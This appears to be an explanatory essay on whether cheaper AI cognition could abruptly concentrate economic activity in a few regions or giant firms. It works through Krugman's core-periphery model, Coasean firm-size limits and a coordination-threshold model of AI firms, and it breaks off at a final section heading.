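# Could cheaper machine cognition suddenly concentrate economic power?

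## The question and the terms it needs

Economic geography studies where people and production settle. In one of the field's best-known results, Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, used a simple model to show that a small fall in transport costs can turn two equal regions into a rich industrial core and a poor farming periphery. The question here is whether the falling cost of machine cognition could cause a similarly sudden concentration. Machine cognition means the information processing, judgement and planning that AI systems do and that their users pay for as computing. Économic activity that many places now share could end up in a few cities or countries, or one or two companies could take over an industry that used to have hundreds.

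A jump would matter more than a slow drift of the same final size. When a region declines a little each year, its tax receipts and vacancy rates show the trend, and its government, workers and firms can adjust. Before a jump, the cause may change for years with almost no visible effect, so past data give little warning and people have less time to respond. Afterwards, reversing the last small change in the cause may not restore the old arrangement.

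### How fast the cost is falling

The answer depends a good deal on what one measures. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. By their comparison, it fell four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than the cost of lithium batteries.

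Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on it at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. The average rate of 13-fold a year would give only about a 47-fold drop over 18 months. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

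Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu built a price index for the whole range of text and code models on sale by joining 21,024 posted prices to an estimate of each model's capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token (the word fragment by which providers bill) fell by about 40% a year at constant quality, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from more capable models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data do not establish a quality-adjusted decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what an employer buys. However, the data include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's figure.

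So machine cognition is getting cheaper on both measures, at a rate somewhere between fast and unprecedented. If there is a critical cost below today's, either rate would eventually bring the cost down to it, but the faster one would do so years sooner.

### Forces and equilibria

Production has increasing returns when the average cost of a unit falls as output rises, usually because some costs are fixed. A bakery that pays 100 a day for its oven and rent, and 1 for the ingredients of each loaf, spends 11 per loaf if it bakes ten and 2 per loaf if it bakes a hundred. It therefore pays to bake in a few places and deliver, which means choosing where to bake. Without increasing returns, every village could bake its own bread at no disadvantage. Falling costs also affect the number of firms. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)* notes a natural tendency towards concentration when a firm that deploys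 AI agents has falling marginal costs, meaning that each additional unit costs less than the last.

An agglomeration force is anything that makes a place more attractive to firms or workers because others are already there. For example, actors move to the city with the theatres, and the theatres stay because the actors are there. In a Nobel Prize (2018) guide, Krugman gives the example of the 80 million people who live in a fairly narrow corridor along the East Coast of the United States. He attributes this concentration to the agglomeration force, not to any special merit of the land. The older literature, following the economist Alfred Marshall, attributes the clustering of a single industry to a shared pool of skilled workers, specialised local suppliers and knowledge spillovers. Knowledge spillovers are the useful knowledge that people and firms gain from others without paying for it,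 often by being near them.

A dispersion force, such as high rents or customers who cannot move, pushes economic activity apart. A plumber may do better in a town with no other plumbers than in a city with fifty. In *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024), the immovable customers are farm workers, whose demand for goods stays where the land is. People's attachments to places also disperse activity. *Persistence and path dependence* (Allen and Donaldson, 2022) models workers whose preferences for particular places differ. The more these preferences differ, the less readily workers all move to the place with the best wages and amenities.

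An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody who could move has a reason to. For example, suppose two equally good bars on opposite sides of a street share a hundred regulars. The regulars like company, so every ten people in a bar add one point to the evening. They dislike queueing, so every ten people also take away *c* points. If the regulars split evenly, both bars are equally pleasant whatever the value of *c*, so the split is an equilibrium.

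Whether the even split lasts depends on *c*. If service is slow and *c* is 1.5, a bar that happens to gain a few customers becomes the worse of the two, and they drift back. The even split is stable, which means that small disturbances die out. If service is quick and *c* is 0.5, the bar that gains a few customers becomes the better one, and more people follow until everyone is there. The even split is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like a pencil balanced on its point. There are now two stable outcomes, everyone on the left or everyone on the right. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that the same conditions allow more than one stable result. Past events determine which one occurs, possibly events as minor as a birthday party that started on the left.

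In this example, the appeal of company is the agglomeration force and queueing is the dispersion force. As the bars gradually speed up their service and *c* falls from 1.5 to 1.01, the number of people in each bar stays the same. When *c* falls further, to 0.99, one of the bars empties.

The example depends on the regulars being identical. If some of them strongly prefer the music on the left and others the music on the right, a slight advantage in company will not move them. Allen and Donaldson find a corresponding result for regions. The path of their model economy is unique and stable when the benefits of being near others today are weaker than the effect of people's differing tastes. Agglomeration forces can therefore produce a jump only if they are strong enough to overcome whatever keeps people apart.

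### What "abrupt" can mean

In the strict sense, an outcome is abrupt when it jumps in response to an arbitrarily small change in its cause, as the crowd does when *c* passes 1. Krugman (1992), in *A Dynamic Spatial Model*, calls this a "catastrophe", a term from mathematics. An abrupt change in this sense can still be slow. If the regulars reconsider their habits only once a year, the losing bar may take years to empty. Krugman also describes a regional version, which he names after southern Italy. Once transport costs fall past the critical point, the weaker region's manufacturing keeps shrinking until none is left, even if transport costs fall no further.

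Outside economics the word often refers to speed. The *Annex VII Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines an abrupt change as one substantially faster than the typical rate of change in a system's history. A change can meet that definition without any jump in the equilibrium, because its cause is moving fast. If a region lost one percentage point of its employment each time the cost of machine cognition halved, it would lose almost four points a year at Epoch's rate of 13-fold a year, since the cost would halve almost four times. That decline would be rapid and painful, but slowing the fall in cost would slow it in proportion, whereas past a true threshold it might not slow the loss at all.

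A third meaning concerns whether a change can be reversed. The glossary of IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, includes a definition of *tipping point* in which a system reorganises and does not return to its initial state even if the drivers of the change abate. A jump can be reversible, though. If service in the two bars slows down again and *c* rises above 1, the crowd spreads back across the street. But if the empty bar has closed and sold its fittings, slower service at the other bar will not reopen it. Allen and Donaldson distinguish persistence, in which the effects of a temporary change fade slowly, from path dependence, in which they are permanent because the economy settles towards a different steady state. The difference may not matter to a worker who loses a job at fifty, but it should matter to a government deciding whether to subsidise a declining region. One large temporary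 push could have a permanent effect under path dependence, but its effect would eventually fade under mere persistence.

People who worry about cheaper machine cognition usually conflate these meanings. A jump in the equilibrium makes a fast and irreversible change more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will be either fast or irreversible. A fast change in the data is weak evidence of a threshold.

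### What "economic power" can mean

Concentration is a rise in the share of activity held by a few places (geographic concentration) or a few firms (firm-level concentration). Either can occur without the other. A supermarket chain may dominate its industry and still have a shop in every town, while fifty independent jewellers may cluster on one street without any of them being dominant.

Economic power is a looser idea, and a share of output is only its most visible part. Income and ownership can be elsewhere. A rural county with a large data centre may host an enormous amount of computing but keep little of the money if the shareholders and most of the engineers live in other places. Nor does a large share of output necessarily give a firm market power, the ability to hold prices above cost. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind,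 describes an industry that tips suddenly into a single giant AI firm. That firm earns no profit, because if it charged more than its costs, a competitor could enter profitably. This follows from how the model is set up, with every active firm breaking even. The result shows that size and market power are logically separate, but it gives no reason to expect that a real giant would lack market power.

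The standard measure of firm-level concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum, and a market with very many firms of similar size scores close to zero. Ten equal firms score 1,000, and if two of them merge, the index rises to 1,200. American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points.

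That presumption infers power from market shares, which are the only data used to calculate the index. The index also combines them into a single number, so very different markets can have similar scores. A market in which one firm has half the sales and fifty others have 1% each scores 2,550, almost the same as the four-firm market above, although the two would be very different for a new entrant or a customer. A sudden rise in the HHI would therefore be good evidence that an industry had consolidated, but finding out whether any firm had gained the ability to overcharge would require data on prices and costs.

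### Four positions

There are four main expectations about what cheaper machine cognition will do. Some could be true at the same time, since a giant firm might spread its offices and machines over a wide area.

- Activity that many places now share could collapse into a few of them once costs fall past a critical level, as manufacturing does in Krugman's model.
- An industry of many firms could tip suddenly towards giant ones when AI systems pass a coordination threshold, the level of ability at working together above which a larger firm always produces more per worker.
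- Cheap expertise could spread activity out, by giving small firms and remote places what only large firms and big cities can afford now.
- Activity could gather in fewer places or fewer firms, but by degrees and roughly in step with the fall in costs.

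## The case for a sudden geographic jump

The idea that economic activity could suddenly concentrate in a few places comes from Krugman's 1991 model of two regions. In that model, activity stays evenly split between the regions through a long fall in trade costs, then suddenly concentrates in one. The model leaves out most of what makes real places differ, but anyone can check each step from its assumptions to the jump, and the argument about AI uses the same steps.

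### Farmers who stay and workers who move

The two regions start out identical. Farmers, who cannot move, are split evenly between them and grow food with constant returns to scale. Food costs nothing to transport, so its price, and therefore a farmer's income, is the same in both regions. Manufacturing workers gradually move to whichever region offers the higher real wage, which is the wage adjusted for the local cost of living.

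Manufacturers have increasing returns because each needs a fixed amount of labour to start production and then a constant amount per unit. Their goods are differentiated, like brands of shoe, and consumers like to buy some of every variety. A new firm therefore does better to launch its own variety than to copy an existing one, and it makes that variety in a single place.

Shipping manufactures between the regions uses some of them up. The trade cost, T, is the number of units that must leave for one to arrive, so at T = 2 half of each shipment is lost on the way. (Krugman's paper uses the inverse, the fraction that arrives.) T covers more than freight. *The New Economic Geography*, Schmutzler's (1999) survey of the field, includes everything that makes prices differ between places, such as import duties and the extra cost of marketing and monitoring at a distance.

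Two more parameters describe what consumers like. Manufacturing's share of their spending is μ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they swap one variety for another: if the price of one variety rises by 1% relative to the rest, its relative sales fall by about σ%. It is convenient to define ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when varieties are close substitutes. A consumer's satisfaction is then

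U = M^μ × F^(1−μ), where M = (c₁^ρ + c₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ).

Here F is the quantity of food, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the quantities of each manufactured variety.

Each firm charges σ/(σ − 1) times its marginal cost, a markup of 25% when σ is 5. New firms enter until profits fall to zero, which leaves all firms in both regions the same size. A region's number of firms is therefore proportional to its manufacturing workforce, so geographic concentration in this model involves no firm-level concentration.

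### What happens when a few workers move

Suppose a few manufacturing workers move from region 2 to region 1, and some firms go with them. The newcomers spend their wages in region 1, so firms there have more customers who can buy without paying the trade cost. Those firms sell more and can pay higher wages (the home-market effect). A given wage also goes further in region 1 (the cost-of-living effect), because the region now makes more of the varieties its residents buy and fewer goods arrive with the trade cost added.

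Both effects attract more workers. The market-crowding effect works against both effects. More firms now compete to sell to the same number of farmers in region 1, so each firm sells less to them and can't pay its workers as much. Meanwhile, the firms that stayed in region 2 face less competition for the farmers there.

High trade costs strengthen all three effects because they make a firm's location matter more. As T falls, all three weaken, and crowding weakens fastest because of how much more a firm sells at home than away. With an even split and σ = 5, each region at T = 2 spends 94% of its manufacturing budget on local goods and 6% on goods from the other region, a gap of 88 percentage points. The home-market effect is roughly proportional to this gap, because newcomers' spending helps local firms only to the extent that people buy locally. The cost-of-living effect is also roughly proportional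 to the gap.

An extra firm in region 1 takes sales mainly in that region, which hurts its neighbours most because they also sell mainly there. The gap therefore counts twice, and crowding is roughly proportional to its square. If falling trade costs halve the gap, the two attractions fall by half and crowding falls by three quarters.

The table gives the model's solution for σ = 5 and μ = 0.4 when one region's share of manufacturing workers rises from 50% to 51%. The wage column combines the home-market and crowding effects.

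| Trade cost T | Share of manufactures bought locally (even split) | Change in wage | Change in cost of living | Change in real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 94% | −0.555% | −0.372% | −0.183% |
| 1.63 | 88% | −0.214% | −0.214% | 0 |
| 1.50 | 84% | −0.123% | −0.167% | +0.044% |

At T = 2, the growing region becomes slightly worse to work in, and the extra workers move back. At T = 1.5, it becomes slightly better, and others follow. These changes are less than a fifth of one per cent, but their direction determines whether migration reverses or reinforces itself. In this example, the money wage is lower in the growing region even at T = 1.5, and workers follow because the cost of living there is lower too.

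Krugman's own example has σ = 4 and μ = 0.3. When half of each shipment arrives (T = 2), real wages are lower in the region with more workers, so the regions converge. When three quarters arrives (T about 1.33), real wages are higher in the region with more workers, and the regions diverge.

### The break point

The break point is the trade cost at which the change in the real wage in the last column is exactly zero. Below it, an even split is unstable. Currie and Kubin (2003), in *Chaos in the Core-Periphery Model*, give a formula that rearranges to

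T^(σ−1) = (ρ + μ)(1 + μ) / ((ρ − μ)(1 − μ)).

For σ = 5 and μ = 0.4, ρ is 0.8, and the formula becomes

T⁴ = (1.2 × 1.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 1.68 / 0.24 = 7,

so T is about 1.63. These are the standard textbook's values, which Barbero and Zofío (2012), in *The multiregional core-periphery model*, also adopt when they extend the model to more regions. They are convenient, and nobody should read them as estimates for a real economy.

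The formula works only if ρ is greater than μ, which economists call the no-black-hole condition. As μ rises towards ρ, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the break point goes to infinity. Once μ exceeds ρ, the attractions outweigh crowding at every trade cost. Krugman says that in this case economies of scale are so large, or manufacturing's share of spending so high, that starting a firm in the empty region is never profitable. With σ = 2, for example, ρ is 0.5, and an economy that spends 60% of its income on manufactures would concentrate at any trade cost.

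Without this condition, the economy is concentrated from the start, so a fall in trade costs cannot cause a sudden shift away from an even split. For such a shift to happen, agglomeration forces must outweigh dispersion forces when trade is cheap but not when it is expensive.

### The sustain point

Whether an existing concentration would last is a separate question, which Krugman solved algebraically in 1991. Suppose every manufacturing worker already lives in region 1, the core. With μ = 0.4, those workers earn 40% of all income and the half of the farmers who live in the core earn 30%, so the core has 70%. The farmers in region 2, the periphery, earn the other 30%.

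Now imagine that one firm opens in the periphery at T = 2, and that it pays the same wage as its rivals. Farmers nearby can buy its product for half of what they pay for a variety from the core. With σ = 5, they spend 2⁴ = 16 times as much on it. Consumers in the core face double the price and spend a sixteenth as much. The firm's sales, as a multiple of a core firm's, are

0.7/16 + 0.3 × 16 ≈ 4.84.

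The firm can use this advantage to raise wages until its higher costs and prices cancel the gain. The highest wage it can pay is the fifth root of 4.84 times the core's, or about 37% more. But its workers must import every other manufactured good, which multiplies their cost of living by 2^0.4, an increase of 32%. They are still about 4% better off than if they had stayed, so others have reason to join them, and the concentration breaks up.

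At T = 1.5 the result is different. The firm could pay only 11% more than the core, while the cost of living would be 18% higher, so it could not recruit anyone. The sustain point is the trade cost at which the higher wage exactly offsets the dearer living:

1 = ((1 + μ)/2) · T^(1−σ−μσ) + ((1 − μ)/2) · T^(σ−1−μσ).

The right-hand side is the periphery's real wage divided by the core's, raised to the power σ. For σ = 5 and μ = 0.4, the condition is

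1 = 0.7 · T^(−6) + 0.3 · T²,

and T is about 1.81. (T = 1 also solves the equation, because location makes no difference when trade is free.) The sustain point is therefore higher than the break point. Concentration can hold itself together at trade costs that are still too high to bring it about.

### Following the trade cost down and back up

If the two regions start with an even split at T = 2.2 and the trade cost falls slowly, at first they only trade more with each other. When T falls below 1.81, concentration becomes possible, but nobody moves, because a worker who left an even split would still be worse off. Between 1.81 and 1.63, the economy has three stable outcomes: the even split, everyone in region 1, and everyone in region 2. *Lecture 3. Core and Periphery*, a set of teaching notes on the textbook version, shows one stable outcome at T = 2.1, three at T = 1.7, and two at T =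 1.5.

In the middle range, only a large disturbance could upset the even split. In a numerical solution of the model at T = 1.7, a region with more than about 83% of manufacturing workers would attract the rest, while a region with 70% would lose workers until the split was even again. As T falls towards 1.63, this tipping share falls towards 50%, until the arrival of a single family is enough to start the concentration.

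Just below 1.63, the even split is no longer stable. Once one region gains a slight lead, its real wage rises above the other's, and workers keep moving there until it has all the manufacturing. An intermediate split, such as 60 to 40, is not stable either. In the abstract of a 1990 version of the paper, Krugman calls the dividing line a "phase boundary" and notes that an economy even slightly past it ends up with all its manufacturing in one region.

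If T then rises back to 1.63, manufacturing stays concentrated, because a worker who moved to the periphery would be about 4% worse off than in the core. Manufacturing spreads out again only when T passes 1.81. Industry therefore gathers at a lower trade cost than the one at which it disperses, unlike the crowd in the example of the two bars, which gathered and dispersed at the same speed of service. If a region lost its industry when T fell from 1.64 to 1.62, its government could not bring the industry back by returning T to 1.64, and would have to raise it above 1.81.

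Real regions are never identical. Schmutzler reports Krugman's simulations for regions that differ slightly in their farming population. As trade costs fall, the larger region's share of manufacturing grows gradually at first, and full concentration becomes the only outcome later. A gradual divergence might therefore come before a jump, but it would be a poor warning because it can also happen with no threshold ahead.

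### Migrants who look ahead

The workers described so far respond only to current wages, but people who move usually care about the next ten years. Foresight might change the critical trade costs, for instance by making workers leave a region before its decline begins.

If migrants bear a cost of moving and correctly foresee future wages, the break point and the sustain point stay the same. Each depends on the sign of a wage difference. The break point depends on whether a small shift of workers leaves the growing region with higher or lower wages than the other region, and the sustain point depends on whether the first worker to leave the core gains or loses. Foresight changes how strongly people respond to the wage difference, and therefore how fast they move, but it doesn't change the sign.

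Foresight does matter in the range where several outcomes are stable. If moving is expensive, history alone determines which outcome occurs, as before. If moving is cheap enough, workers might all leave one of two evenly populated regions because each expects the others to go, and their arrival in the other region would confirm that expectation. The jump could then happen while T was still above 1.63. Shared expectations cannot, however, reverse full concentration while T is below the sustain point.

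Krugman later examined such self-fulfilling expectations in a related model. According to Schmutzler, they can prevail only if interest rates and moving costs are low and the gains from clustering are large. Krugman concluded that they are unlikely to shift a whole manufacturing core from one region to another, because moving so many people and factories quickly would cost too much. They may matter more for competition between individual cities.

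The timing of moves matters more than foresight. In the standard model, workers relocate continuously, a few at a time. Currie and Kubin keep almost everything else in that model but have workers move in waves, once per period. Workers can then overshoot, with too many arriving in one period and too many leaving in the next. Manufacturing may cycle between the regions or fluctuate chaotically. An economy may even end up fully concentrated at a trade cost where a worker would gain by leaving the core. The two critical points are therefore reliable only if people adjust smoothly.

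Other simplifications matter more for how complete the concentration would be. The model leaves out the housing market, congestion and differences in where workers like to live. Rising rents and crowded roads usually leave some industry in the periphery, according to Schmutzler's survey, and varied tastes can soften the jump itself. Work on larger maps continues in *Bifurcation mechanism at a sustain point of a long narrow economy* (Ikeda, Aizawa and Gaspar, 2026), which studies chains of cities such as those on Japan's main island.

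### Countries whose workers stay at home

Concentration in Krugman's model depends on mass migration, so the model describes regions within a country better than it describes countries. An engineer can move from Ohio to California far more easily than from Portugal to Japan. If the jump depended on workers crossing borders, immigration law would prevent most jumps between countries.

Schmutzler credits the economist Anthony Venables with the seminal 1996 alternative, in which workers do not migrate and firms buy from one another. Krugman and Venables develop a similar model in *Globalization and the inequality of nations* (1995), with two countries, North and South. Each country can farm or manufacture, and its workers can switch between the two but cannot emigrate. Manufacturers sell to consumers and to other manufacturers, as a bearing maker sells to a pump maker.

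When an extra manufacturer opens in the North, it competes with the firms already there and cuts their profits. If firms bought nothing from one another, this competition would keep industry spread out. But the new firm also supplies parts that local firms can buy without the trade cost, which lowers their costs through a cost linkage, or forward linkage. It buys parts as well, which raises its neighbours' sales through a demand linkage, or backward linkage. Once trade costs fall below a critical value, the two linkages outweigh the extra competition. More firms then open in the North, workers there move from farms to factories, and the South loses its industry even though nobody has emigrated.

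This model also says more about incomes. In Krugman's model the manufacturing workers all end up in the core, and the periphery loses them along with their firms. In the two-country model, workers in the periphery remain there while demand for their labour falls. If manufacturing is a large enough part of the economy, real wages rise in the core and fall in the periphery. (At still lower trade costs, the periphery's cheap labour draws industry back.)

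Krugman and Venables made modest claims for their model. The paper's working title was "History of the World, Part I", and they wrote that such large trends can be explained by a single cause only with tongue in cheek. They thought it highly likely that other factors, such as changes in production technology, had done more than falling transport costs to shift the advantage between regions. They did establish that a core and a periphery can emerge between countries that begin with the same technology, tastes and number of workers.

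A jump in one industry need not create a poor country. Schmutzler also summarises a later version of the model, in which Krugman and Venables gave each country two industries whose firms buy mostly from others in the same industry. When trade costs fall in this version, each industry gathers in a different country, and both countries keep a manufacturing sector. Schmutzler found mixed evidence for it. The United States is more integrated than Europe and has more specialised regions, which fits the model, but by some measures regions within Europe had become less specialised over decades in which European integration presumably deepened.

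### Services that AI might untie from their customers

None of these models includes AI, so applying them to machine cognition requires arguing that it would lower a trade cost. That argument is most promising for services that are spread out today because they are hard to deliver from a distance.

In Krugman's informal account of the early nineteenth-century United States, weak economies of scale and costly transport kept suppliers of goods and services close to the farmers who bought from them, and small towns met most local needs that farms could not. Much of the service sector is still local in this way. A town has its own bookkeepers, solicitors, tutors and advertising agencies, partly because clients want someone who speaks their language, knows the local rules and can come to the office when a problem arises.

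Suppose AI systems take over much of what a local presence now provides. They translate fluently, apply any district's tax rules, answer questions at any hour and check work done a thousand miles away. A bookkeeping firm in one city could then serve clients in every other city almost as well as the local firms do. In the model, T for bookkeeping would fall, and the sector would become footloose, as manufacturing did when the railways came.

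The warning signs might be slight. With the textbook values, and with "manufactures" now standing for these newly tradable services, each region buys about 1% of them from the other at T = 3 and 11% at T = 1.7. At T = 1.7 each region still has half of the industry and exports as much as it imports, so neither appears to be losing. Employment stays flat until T reaches 1.63, when imports are 12.5% and the next small improvement in remote service sets off the collapse of one region's industry.

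The strongest version of the case for a geographic jump is that the same AI systems could also lower trade costs in many services at around the same time. When bookkeepers leave a region, local solicitors and advertising agencies lose their spending. One sector's departure could therefore trigger others, even if each would have left at a different trade cost on its own. In most rich countries, services that are spread across regions employ far more people than factories do, so a collapse of this kind could affect more workers than the decline of a manufacturing region does.

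In the models, a small fall in the trade cost T past the break point can drive a sector out of a region if the sector has increasing returns, differentiated products, some customers who stay put, and workers or suppliers who make a cluster more attractive as it grows. A minor early lead can decide which region loses the sector, and restoring the old trade cost may not bring it back. These results follow mathematically from the models' assumptions, but the premises about AI are conjecture, and some are shaky.

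One conjecture is that AI lowers the cost of serving distant customers as well as the cost of doing the work. The difference is decisive in Krugman's model because, as Currie and Kubin point out, neither the fixed labour a firm needs nor the labour it needs per unit affects the ratio of real wages between the regions. If AI halved the cost of preparing a set of accounts everywhere, accounts would be cheaper, but the break point would not change and bookkeepers would not relocate.

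It is also a guess that T would stop falling in the range where clusters hold together firmly. With the textbook values, leaving the core reduces real wages most, by about 8%, when T is near 1.28. The loss shrinks to 5% at T = 1.1 and to 1.4% at T = 1.02. A service delivered entirely over the internet could end up with T close to 1, where a modest difference in rent would outweigh the advantage of the core. The case for a jump therefore depends on AI making distance much less important, but still important enough for the cluster to matter.

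The remaining difficulty is that few workers may move. Krugman's process depends on workers who follow the firms and spend their wages where they settle. If AI systems do most of the bookkeeping, the firm that wins the national market has a small payroll, so the home-market effect is weak. The firm's profits may go to shareholders who live anywhere.

The linked-firm model avoids this problem because it does not require migration. AI-based service firms might cluster because they buy specialised data, testing and legal advice from one another. But these purchases give firms a reason to cluster only as long as the inputs are cheaper to buy nearby, and if AI made bookkeeping easy to sell at a distance, it could do the same for what bookkeepers buy.

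## The case for a sudden rise of giant firms

In Krugman's model every firm stays the same size, however tightly the firms cluster, so an argument that machine cognition will produce giant firms has to start elsewhere. It usually starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why one firm does not produce everything if organising work inside firms saves money.

### Why firms stop growing

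Firms have good reasons to grow. A shop with thirty employees can hire specialists to buy, sell and keep the books, instead of relying on one person to do all three. Growth may also lead to a monopoly, and the economist Frank Knight argued in 1933 that this prospect alone would push firms to expand indefinitely.

Coase argued that coordination gets harder as a firm grows, so the firm stops growing when organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from another firm. Imas and colleagues give the example of a team that builds and documents a piece of software. Two people working side by side can both keep the whole design in mind and fix a mismatch immediately. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, lose details whenever work changes hands, and start to pursue their own subteam's goals. The number of working relationships also rises from one to 190.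 Managers reduce that number, but their attention is limited too.

These problems arise partly because people can attend to and remember only so much. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so a colleague who takes over their work gets an incomplete summary of what they knew. Employees also have careers of their own, and what is good for an employee's career may be bad for the firm.

### Limits that may belong to people

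In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that these limits seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and copies of one model can hand over everything they are working with, such as an entire codebase, where a person would write a memo. Designers could also in principle train agents not to shirk, which would make much of management unnecessary. But Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are really trying to achieve.

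They describe two ways firms could outgrow the old limits. One works through scale. Suppose a firm uses agents to handle insurance claims and trains them further on the record of each claim. Human claims handlers also learn on the job, but they eventually stop improving and can't copy thirty years of experience into a new recruit. If agents keep improving with more data, the firm with the most claims has the best agents, which brings it still more claims. But their continued improvement is a conjecture. Data used for prediction, such as forecasting demand, is known to have diminishing returns, and data used to train agents might too.

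The other works through scope, the range of industries in which a firm operates. Agents trained for one industry may also be good at another, and cheaper coordination would let a firm maintain many unrelated skills. Hadfield and Koh expect this to cause a "sudden phase transition" from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

The idea that giant firms could rise suddenly comes from an earlier model, which Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) built in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* to explain how internet companies grew into conglomerates by buying other firms. In it, firms hold scarce capabilities that make them competitive in various markets. They can merge to pool capabilities, split up, or acquire capabilities that no firm holds yet, and an industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable. As markets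 come to value more of the same capabilities, the upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm rise abruptly.

A standard fact about networks gives some intuition for how giant firms could arise suddenly. If one draws 250 links at random among a thousand points, the largest connected group usually has only a dozen or so points. With 750 links, it usually has more than half of the points. If the points are markets, and a link means that two markets reward the same capability, a moderate number of new links could join many small businesses into one very large one.

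Applying this model to AI raises two difficulties. First, it assumes that capabilities are scarce. A retailer that wants an excellent logistics team may have to buy the company that employs it, but if every retailer can rent the same AI, none of them needs a merger to get it. The model would apply only if firms kept something exclusive, perhaps the data their agents generate. Second, a conglomerate need not dominate any industry. A company with 5% of the sales in each of forty industries would be enormous, yet it would barely affect the HHI in any of them.

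### Competence and coordination

In a model by Imas and colleagues, any firm can run any number of copies of the same AI at a fixed price per copy. No firm has exclusive capabilities, so if a giant firm appears, its advantage comes from size alone.

The model has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

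In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which a single low score drags down. A team of only coders has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while an even mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. Six coders together produce 5.0 units each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. A well-matched human team can therefore beat an AI that is more competent than anyone on the team.

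For a firm with m workers, human or AI,

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m).

L is the firm's competence, y is the average coordination ability of its workers, and φ, which is 7/4 in the example, sets the gains from dividing up the work. The exponential term represents those gains, and it rises quickly at first and then levels off at about 5.75. The term (1+m)^y represents what workers gain by building on each other's output, and the division by 1+m represents attention spread over more colleagues. When y is below 1, these last two terms together reduce output per worker as the firm grows.

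Output per worker peaks where one more worker adds as much through the division of work as it costs in coordination. That happens when φ/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), so the firm's best size is

m* = φ/(1−y) − 1.

Coders and writers have a coordination ability of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Twelve coders in a single firm would produce 4.8 units each instead of 5.0, so they form two firms. The table shows the best firm size for better coordinators and, using the same formula, how much output per worker a firm would lose at ten times its best size.

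| Average coordination (y) | Best size (m*) | Output per worker lost at ten times the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.4% |

The formula for the best size includes neither competence nor the price of computing. If AI becomes twice as skilled or half as expensive, it may take over more of the work, but firms that use only AI will have the same number of agents as before. So in this model, cheaper machine cognition does not create giant firms unless it also improves coordination. Cheaper computing might improve coordination indirectly, if agents used more of it to read each other's work carefully, but the model treats coordination ability as given.

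### Crossing the threshold

The best size grows without limit as y approaches 1, so the coordination threshold is y = 1. Above it, no best size exists, because workers gain more from each additional colleague than they lose in divided attention. Imas and colleagues call an AI with y above 1 "supercooperative".

They prove two results about what happens as the market becomes very large. Below the threshold, the industry grows by adding more firms of the same kind, and each firm's share of the market shrinks towards zero. Above the threshold, the industry concentrates until almost all output comes from firms as large as the market itself, and a version of the HHI approaches its maximum. If y is 1.1, for example, doubling a very large firm's output raises its costs by only 88%, and splitting the same output between two firms would cost about 6.5% more.

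Both results are limits, and a real market is finite. Suppose an industry has work for 17,500 agents. The formula for the best size implies about a hundred firms when y is 0.99, ten when it is 0.999, and one when it is 0.9999. The industry is down to a single firm before y reaches the threshold, and the number of firms falls steeply but never jumps. In an industry a hundred times larger, the number falls from a hundred to one between 0.9999 and 0.999999. This range narrows as the market grows, but the change is strictly abrupt only in an infinitely large market, where the range shrinks to a point. A government might not notice the difference between a steep fall and a jump. Imas and colleagues warn that an improvement in coordination too small to register on any benchmark could reorganise an economy near its tipping point.

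Another reason to doubt a clean jump is that output per worker hardly depends on firm size near the threshold, as the table shows. At y = 0.99, a firm that is ten times too large loses only 1.4% of its output per worker. Just above the threshold, at y = 1.01, a firm with a million agents produces only about 7% more per agent than a firm with a thousand. The model assumes perfect competition, so a 7% advantage is enough to drive every smaller firm out of the market. Without perfect competition, loyal customers or a merger ban could easily outweigh that advantage.

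This also means that giant firms might emerge before the threshold. The model lacks Knight's incentive to expand, because no firm in it can earn a monopoly profit. Once y reached 0.99, a real firm hoping for a monopoly profit could grow far past its best size at little cost, and competition authorities would hinder it more than poor coordination would.

### Four kinds of AI

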